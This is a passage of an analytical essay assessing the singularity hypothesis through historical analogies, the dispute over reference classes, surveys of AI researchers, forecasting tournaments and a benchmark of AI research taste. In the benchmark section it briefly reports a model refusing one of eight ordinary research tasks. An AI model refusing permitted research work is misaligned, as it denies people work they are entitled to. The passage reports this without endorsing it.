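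Paul Bartha thinks these conditions are slightly too strict. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), he asks for a clear relationship in the known case that could also hold in the new one, but it need not be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to find out. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, but they went together so regularly that the guess was reasonable.

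As Franklin's conclusion implies, a good analogy usually makes a hypothesis worth testing but does not confirm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a Bayesian reason. People already know the facts in most analogies, so there is no new observation to raise the probability. Some philosophers therefore use analogies to set the prior probability. People knew about the industrial revolution before Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines, so it can help them decide how surprising an intelligence explosion would be. They would still need new evidence to raise the probability above that prior.

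### The evolution of human intelligence

The human brain shows that matter can produce general intelligence, and that an unguided process like natural selection can arrange matter to do so. To extend this to machines, an advocate need only assume that nothing essential depends on biology. That assumption is now fairly safe for the abilities an intelligence explosion requires, such as programming and designing experiments, because AI systems already do a good deal of this work.

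Human evolution is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Everyone who asks how hard it is belongs to a species that evolved intelligence, and this would be true whether intelligence evolves on one planet in ten or one in a trillion.

Advocates also use evolution to judge how fast a singularity could unfold. Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations, or roughly 19,000 years for humans, to spread through a population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interlocking parts in a day. Before life began, complex order appeared even more slowly than it did under evolution, so a graph of how fast it appeared on Earth would jump twice, once with the first living things and once with human designers.

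The shift from natural selection to human engineering is good support for the claim that progress can speed up enormously when a new kind of process takes over design. The analogy applies to AI only if an AI doing research differs from a human engineer as much as the engineer differs from natural selection. A system that reasons much as people do, but faster and in more copies, might bring a large gain but not a jump of that size.

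The comparison with chimpanzees, which Muehlhauser used, has a similar weakness. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, the part most involved in planning. Yudkowsky points out that humans accomplish far more than four times as much, and attributes most of the difference to better algorithms in the brain. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that people owe their special abilities to their mastery of tools rather than their biology.

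Over the past ten thousand years, people went from the first farms to computers while their brains barely changed. From this, Narayanan and Kapoor can conclude that brains did not drive progress, while Yudkowsky concludes that progress would have been faster if people could also have improved their brains. Chimpanzees raised among humans do not become engineers, and humans did not become engineers until they had accumulated a great deal of knowledge, so both brains and knowledge were necessary. Nobody knows how much each contributed, so we cannot use the rise of humans to estimate a growth rate for machines.

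Narayanan and Kapoor also object that species cannot be placed on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with a parody in which the same reasoning would show that no machine can be larger than a human. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human in one sense and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. The reply is convincing for very large gaps in intelligence, but Chalmers's proportionality thesis would still need a scale.

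### Farming and industry as jumps in growth

The economist Robin Hanson measures the singularity by economic growth and compares it with earlier jumps in the growth rate. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he lists four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth was fairly steady between these jumps. Hanson thought that another jump was perhaps overdue and would be substantially overdue in a century. The jump would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to a month, compared with about every fifteen years now.

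The list is a strong objection to the claim that growth can never be much faster than it is today, since a forager or a medieval farmer could have said the same and been wrong. The list is a much weaker guide to when another jump would come and how fast growth would then be. The gaps between the four events shrank by a factor of about 300 and then by about 200. If the next gap had shrunk as much, another jump would have come around the middle of the nineteenth century. Hanson's later estimate of the new doubling time was also much shorter than his 1998 estimate. And a historian can produce the acceleration by choosing which events to count, which was Myers's objection to Kurzweil's chart.

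Hesse's test also requires the earlier jumps to share a cause with the coming one. The list of jumps alone does not provide one, but Hanson's picture of the future does. He expects people to scan human brains and run them as software, so that anyone with money for computers can buy skilled workers almost at once. Technology would then lead to more workers again, restarting the loop between people and technology that drove population growth for most of history.

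The record of past growth jumps supports transformative AI better than it supports an intelligence explosion. Hanson's model contains copies of ordinary human minds and nothing more intelligent. After each earlier jump, growth settled at a new steady rate, whereas in an explosion each improvement speeds up the next. Someone who takes the record at face value should expect growth to jump and then hold steady at the faster rate.

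The industrial revolution could also be too modest a comparison. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and asks what they will move to when machines replace brains. Through all the industrial growth so far, the number of human thinkers has limited how fast anyone could find new ideas, and AI might remove that limit.

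### Electricity and the slow spread of new technology

Critics of the singularity hypothesis prefer more recent comparisons. In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI will transform society, but expect this to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. With electricity, the last step was slow. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, and then changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They had to learn this by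 trial and error in one industry after another.

This is a better analogy than most because it describes how the delay came about. It also passes Bartha's test for much of the economy. A hospital that adopts AI has to reorganise its work, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, even if the model is more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A program can teach itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

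How fast AI appears to be spreading depends on whether one counts the people who use it or how much they use it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone about six, but newer technologies have tended to spread faster. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can try a product long before they depend on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

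The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology cites a survey in which most doctors used AI in some form, often to transcribe notes, but the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year. More recent figures from Stanford HAI show the same split among organisations, 70% of which use generative AI in at least one function, though their use of AI agents is still at an early stage.

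The AI Futures Project's main reply is that slow adoption in hospitals would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because the explosion would start inside AI companies. It argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, and AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. AI has since come to write most of Anthropic's code, which supports the reply. People had to redesign factories around the motor, whereas AI companies hope that AI will do much of the redesigning, and this is a critical difference in Bartha's sense.

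Narayanan and Kapoor respond that AI cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. Experiments on people, for instance, take time and can cause social harm however clever the experimenter is. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would transform medicine within weeks, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI systems could rapidly improve AI software, for which the main outside limit is computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

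*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI will be continuous with past technologies. AI's effects may well be gradual at first and still eventually differ from theirs. The comparison with electricity therefore supports a claim about how soon most people will notice AI in their jobs, but it is little evidence of how capable laboratory systems could become.

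### The quarrel over reference classes

These comparisons are part of a dispute about method. The outside view is a prediction from the record of similar cases, called the reference class. The inside view is a prediction from the details of the case at hand, and it tends to be too optimistic. For example, people predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each trip. Hanson recommends the outside view for the singularity because errors accumulate quickly when people reason through the details of an event they have never seen.

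Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that inflation was high when unemployment was low, a pattern called the Phillips curve. In the 1970s America's central bank accepted more inflation in the hope of reducing unemployment. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the pattern shifted. Lucas concluded that a past regularity may fail once somebody changes what produced it, so forecasters need to understand its causes.

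In an early conversation, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why a chart showed Moore's law continuing unchanged even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the law going. Yudkowsky argues that engineers produce Moore's law, so much faster engineers should change it. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would live through a year in 31 seconds, and through the time from Socrates to Alan Turing in about 21 hours. They would hardly need another eighteen months to design the next chip, though building it might still take time.

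The example shows that the old rate would probably fail, but not what the new one would be. Hanson made this complaint when he and Yudkowsky debated the subject in 2008. He argued that it is far too easy to invent new theories, and that people should first test them on familiar cases. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's forecasts were far too low because they left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson answered that a model usually has to leave out something important. Each found a real weakness in the other's method, but these weaknesses don't show which forecast is closer to the truth.

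Another difficulty with the outside view is that someone has to choose the reference class. Suppose we ask whether a much faster-growing economy will replace the industrial one, as people who expect a singularity believe. Hanson's class contains three earlier periods of growth, dominated in turn by animals with brains, human foragers and farmers, and a faster period followed each of them. A commenter whom Yudkowsky cites put the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", with "a 0% success rate". We can compare the two classes with Laplace's rule, which turns a record of *s* successes in *n* cases into a probability of (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The counts of predictions below are invented for illustration.

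| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier periods of growth | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| Predicted new worlds | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| The same, plus five predictions that came true | 55 | 5 | 11% |

The choice of reference class moves the estimate from 2% to 80% before anyone considers evidence about AI. The choice of members matters too, since one can easily reach 0% by counting the prophets who announced the end of the world and leaving out the people who expected machines to change how everyone lived.

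Failed prophecies show that people often predict a new world when none is coming, so such a prediction should do little to raise the probability of one. But the failures do not make a transformation less likely than it was before anyone predicted it, and farming and industry both arrived without reliable predictions.

Yudkowsky proposes using the outside view only when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Next year's shopping meets this test, but the singularity does not. He treats it as a warning sign when everyone finds a different reference class obvious. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) have since added another class, social technologies, and they criticise writers who treat AI as a magical solvent for human institutions.

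Yudkowsky wants a causal model that fits the records for evolution, chess programs, chips and the economy together, rather than a single reference class. He admits that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. A modeller can also choose assumptions as freely as a historian can choose cases, though Hanson's rule of testing ideas on familiar cases helps to limit that freedom. The estimates of returns to research partly satisfy both men, because economists measured them in fields with a record, such as computer chess and computer vision, before anyone applied them to self-improving AI. As a further safeguard, archaeologists combine several moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence.

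### Disagreements about the history of technology

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about transformative AI are mostly about how technology has changed and will change, and only secondarily about the AI systems themselves. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis make rival long-range forecasts, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful ones.

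Fisher and Severini trace the division to three questions: whether intelligence is possible outside biology and whether we could recognise it; how long a period of history a forecaster should use; and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it, keep level with them or fall behind. They hold that science cannot prove an answer to any of these.

Fisher and Severini's examples show how much a forecast can depend on an assumption about history. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production into a general law of acceleration and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis made the opposite mistake when he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. When Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92% of Americans were online, and the share was still rising.

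The argument explains why people who agree about present AI systems still expect different futures, but it makes the dispute sound less open to evidence than it is. An intelligence explosion requires machines that can do research, and people can test for that whether or not philosophers would call the machines intelligent. Economists who estimate the returns to AI research are trying to measure roughly whether innovation is outpacing its obstacles. Their results are still too uncertain to settle the matter, which leaves room for assumptions about history, but better data would reduce the need for those assumptions.

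Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they need favourable answers to all three questions, and that anyone who calls the change inevitable must also be certain of those answers. This is a fair criticism of Good's "unquestionably" and of Kurzweil, who has called the singularity our destiny. Someone who says only that a singularity is possible or fairly likely has much less to prove.

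Fisher and Severini add that belief in powerful AI can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think it is inevitable race to build it first. This makes the historical comparisons harder to use. Advocates treat rising investment in AI as a sign of where the technology is going, but some investors are putting money in because they already believe the forecast, and that investment could shrink if they changed their minds.

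## The opinions of experts and forecasters

People who cannot judge a question themselves usually ask an expert, but experts can be wrong about the future of their own field. In 1965 few people knew AI better than Herbert Simon, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop and helped write some of the first AI programs. That year he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

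An expert's forecast, like any other observation, is evidence if the expert is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false, so one bad forecast does not make expert opinion worthless. Whether forecasts of human-level AI meet this condition depends on whether forecasters have been able to learn from their mistakes, how independent they are of one another, and why we hear from these forecasters and not from others.

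### When an expert's opinion is evidence

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, summarise psychologists' findings that experts do well when they repeat a task, learn quickly whether they were right and can break the problem into parts. Weather forecasters, for example, make hundreds of forecasts a year and find out within a day whether it rained. When feedback comes late or never, experts' performance falls steeply.

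Forecasters of human-level AI lack nearly all the conditions that help experts judge well. The event happens once, nobody has built the machine, and many forecasters will retire before the date they predict. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition clearly in the forecasters' favour, which is that everybody expects them to make errors. A good record on nearer questions could partly make up for this, but as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, no expert has a record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.

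Asking more people helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose that each forecaster's date is typically wrong by 10 years, and that ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The typical error of the average of *n* forecasts, in years, is then:

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 years. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts is typically wrong by 1 year. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 7.1 years, and asking 2,778 people instead of 100 still leaves it wrong by about 7.1. AI forecasters read the same papers, try the same models and quote the same few people, so their errors are probably far from independent.

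Forecasters are also self-selected, since someone who expects AI to change everything is more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer questions about it. The heads of AI companies are the extreme case, because they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected AI to be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, expected a system more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, but none had appeared by then. Company heads do, however, see new systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and suggests adding a few years to their dates.

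### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so their criticism came from researchers who take the singularity seriously. Two colleagues had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year and attributed 62 to experts and 33 to journalists, writers and amateurs.

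The experts' dates covered the whole range and often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The time horizons of the 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed much like those of the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

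If forecasts really do cluster around twenty years away, that undermines them, because a person who says "about twenty years" whether AI is near or far provides no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1). But two-thirds of the experts chose some other distance, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves call the clustering weak evidence. The similarity between experts and non-experts also doesn't prove that expertise adds nothing, since a journalist who interviews researchers will repeat their dates. The spread of the forecasts is the stronger finding, because when experts differ by fifty years, most of them must be badly wrong whichever year turns out to be right.

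### Asking the researchers

Surveys can reach experts who would not choose to publish a prediction, and they show that experts have not always predicted AI within twenty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) cites a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would match adult human intelligence. Only 17% chose twenty years, and 25% chose more than fifty. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of the 123 respondents thought that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought that they never would.

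Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked in which year it would have a 50% chance of existing. Of the 549 people surveyed, 170 answered, and the median answer was 2040.

The survey's results show how the choice of respondents can affect forecasts. It covered four groups, and 72 of the 170 answers came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, most of whom wanted the field to pursue it. In that group 65% replied, compared with 29% of the hundred most cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference group's median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and the cited authors' was 2050. The groups differed more about what would follow. The conference group gave a median probability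 of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching that level, and the cited authors gave 50%.

The largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views would not be the only ones to reply. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

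In 2022 a similar survey had put the 50% date at 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In the six years before that, it had moved by only one year. Experts should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but such a large shift in so short a time suggests that the earlier date was poorly supported.

Grace and colleagues also asked about the intelligence explosion, which makes their survey the most relevant to the singularity hypothesis. They described the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years, and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance". Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions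 within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that they would be within thirty years.

The median answers to these questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the last figure rose from 50% to 60%. AI changed enormously over those years. Either the researchers thought these changes had no bearing on an intelligence explosion, or they answered "about even" because they did not know.

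### Evidence of belief and evidence of the event

The 2023 survey is a good record of what AI researchers believe. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were somewhat less likely to reply, but seniority had little effect on opinions. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. The results show that AI researchers as a group neither dismiss an intelligence explosion as fantasy nor expect one.

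The 7.6% also means that most respondents were giving an opinion on something they had not thought about much, and their answers varied with the wording, as one would expect. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance within a given number of years. The 50% date was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply. The combined answer was 2116, nearly seventy years later than for tasks, though the two events are almost the same. The forecasts even put the automation of the AI researcher's job after the date when machines would outperform people at everything.

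Survey results also depend on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. To get a headline date, an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

Reports of surveys can also misstate what people were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In comments on *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out that the institute had reported one result as the experts' probability of an outcome, when the question had asked them to predict the panel's later opinion. The institute corrected its report.

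The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. That date is three years later than the one in Grace and colleagues' survey, even though AI had advanced for two and a half more years. The panel's definition of AGI is also easier to meet than theirs, because it covers only non-physical work. The panel's later date may reflect its inclusion of economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious than AI authors, and its members may expect their colleagues to be slow to agree. An expert forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore depends on which experts are asked and what they are asked.

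### Forecasts that events have tested

The forecasts that have already come due are the best guide to how reliable expert opinion is. The think tank Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 survey's forecasts of nearer milestones and found a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster would score 0. The experts did only a little better than someone who always answers 50%, who would score 0.25. The scorer warned that some of his judgements about which milestones AI had reached were subjective.

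A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022. Its 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and the others superforecasters, answered 172 questions. By 2025, the answers to 38 were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

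| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so by Bayes' rule that result alone multiplies the odds that the experts had the better picture of AI progress by 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. The four outcomes are not independent tests, because a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them.

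The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So we cannot correct their forecasts simply by assuming they are too pessimistic about technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, as one would expect if some of their errors were independent, but it did not beat the program either. This agrees with the review of technology forecasts that Muehlhauser cited in favour of trends over experts.

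People who follow AI closely can forecast its progress well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results at the end of 2025 with the forecasts of 421 people, collected in a survey that opened around the end of 2024. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were slightly too high for software repair (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for cybersecurity problems (62% forecast, 82% actual).

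The respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning at a combined rate of $16 billion a year, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The organisers had recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, so even a group more bullish about AI than almost anyone had underestimated the companies' revenue.

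In a survey of the LEAP panel that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's scale would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR's trend since then has been one doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that would close the remaining gap in about two weeks.

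### Too much or too little

The direction of the errors has changed over time. Simon and others who forecast human-level AI decades ahead, mostly before interest in the field slumped in the 1980s and 1990s, overestimated progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions that had been resolved on the forecasting site Metaculus by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters were still overestimating progress. Since 2022, experts forecasting test results one to four years ahead have mostly underestimated progress.

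The early failures look more one-sided than they were, because a forecast that is too early fails when its date passes, while one that is too late fails only when the event happens. Every forecast of human-level AI that had failed by 2012 was therefore too early. If such a system appeared in 2030, forecasts of 2050 or never would also fail.

The recent errors don't show that today's forecast dates for AGI are too late, either. A forecaster can underestimate test scores and still overestimate their effects, as the 421 forecasters did with public concern. But the errors do undermine a common argument against early dates, that AI experts always promise too much.

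### Forecasts about mathematics

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad much sooner than most forecasters in the tournament had expected. Experts disagree widely about harder problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved one by 2025. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought AI would write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a problem of this kind without human help. Their combined forecast placed such a solution later than machines that outperform people at every task, which is again inconsistent.

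In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecasts of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those who gave low figures often argued that such problems require deep new concepts, which current kinds of systems could not produce. One of them cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

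The question's rules also made 2027 very unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains that the Clay Institute must recognise a solution, which it does only once two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept it. The one prize it has awarded took seven years. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Some of the panel's low figures came from reading these rules carefully and others from doubts that current kinds of AI could do such work. We can't tell these apart from the figures alone, so there is reason to ask experts for their arguments as well as their numbers.

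Mayland's account also shows that forecasters can depend heavily on one another. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company might solve a Millennium problem within a year and a half. Many other panelists who gave high figures cited the same remark, so their agreement partly reflected one person's opinion.

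In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can forecast results that take a known amount of hard work, but not results that need a new insight. They said this is why mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem, and used one of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, as an example. The panel's answers fit this view, since for 2030 the top quarter of experts gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter at most 10%. If Armstrong and Sotala are right, a forecaster who says an intelligence explosion is far off because it needs new ideas does not know how soon those ideas will come.

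Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) sets a stricter test for the Millennium problems, requiring an AI to solve one "operating independently" and the proof to be published in a journal. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. They gave about a quarter of the probability to dates before 2030 and another quarter to dates after August 2045.

### What disagreement shows

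Experts who study the same subject often give very different probabilities. In the LEAP survey on Millennium problems, the highest tenth of experts' forecasts for 2040 were at least 95% and the lowest tenth were at most 10%. Experts would probably disagree just as much today whether or not a singularity was coming, so their disagreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives little reason to think the event unlikely, though critics of the hypothesis sometimes treat it as one. The disagreement does show that the shared evidence is too weak to bring informed people to agreement, and a claim with such weak evidence is not well confirmed.

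Greater uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can make an early arrival more probable. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 2050 and her uncertainty follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 10 years, the chance of AGI by 2030 is about 2%. If disagreement among experts leads her to double the standard deviation to 20 years, the chance rises to 16%. Armstrong and Sotala advised readers to increase their uncertainty about any AI date dramatically, which widens the range in both directions.

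Whether an intelligence explosion will happen at all is a different question, because people who don't know are left with their prior probability, which may be far from 50%. Grace and colleagues received a median answer of "about even chance," but this should not move a reader to 50% if most of the people who gave that answer meant only that they did not know.

Forecasters' track records have not yet settled such disputes. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of this century. Among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People with opposite views of the long run can evidently still agree about the next year, as Häggström and Sumpter could agree about the data of 2013.

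The Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring the two sides together by recruiting 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. The participants therefore looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

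The tournament's next questions also resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the odds in favour of the experts' view will rise ninefold. If he has not, they will fall by a factor of only 1.09, so four more years without AGI would provide almost no evidence about which group was right.

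## Tests on the AI systems that exist

A forecast for 2030 takes years to test, but researchers can give a current AI system a task and see the result within days. These tests can't directly confirm an intelligence explosion, because there is none to observe. The closest substitute is to measure whether AI systems can already do the research that improves AI, which an explosion would require.

### Choosing experiments

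Besides writing code, AI research involves deciding which problem to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results when somebody else has chosen the problem.

They wrote eight tasks modelled on the work of AI companies and kept them secret so that no model could learn the answers. They published a similar task that is not part of the test. In it, the model gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unsorted web text in nine languages and must pick the 500 million that will best train a small language model.

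The model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out on a single chip and reports the score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours of computing. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

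If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 on seven of the eight tasks and refused to do the other one. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are few tasks and a model's results vary greatly between them. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

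The models' final scores, measured against the experts', have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold because progress slows late in a run, so a small lead saves many hours. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score and the expert reaches 1 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.12 ahead matches the expert's final score after 40 / 2^1.2 hours, or about 17. Its multiplier is 2.3, but its final result is only 12% better. The multiplier is the right measure of how much research a fixed supply of chips can support, but a poor guide to how far beyond people the models can go.

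Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model look for new ideas in 540 of the AI systems' submissions. It found no component that was missing from the published literature, either in those submissions or in roughly 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% altered an existing method. Forty hours of computing may be too little for either people or AI systems to invent something new.

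### Research without a score

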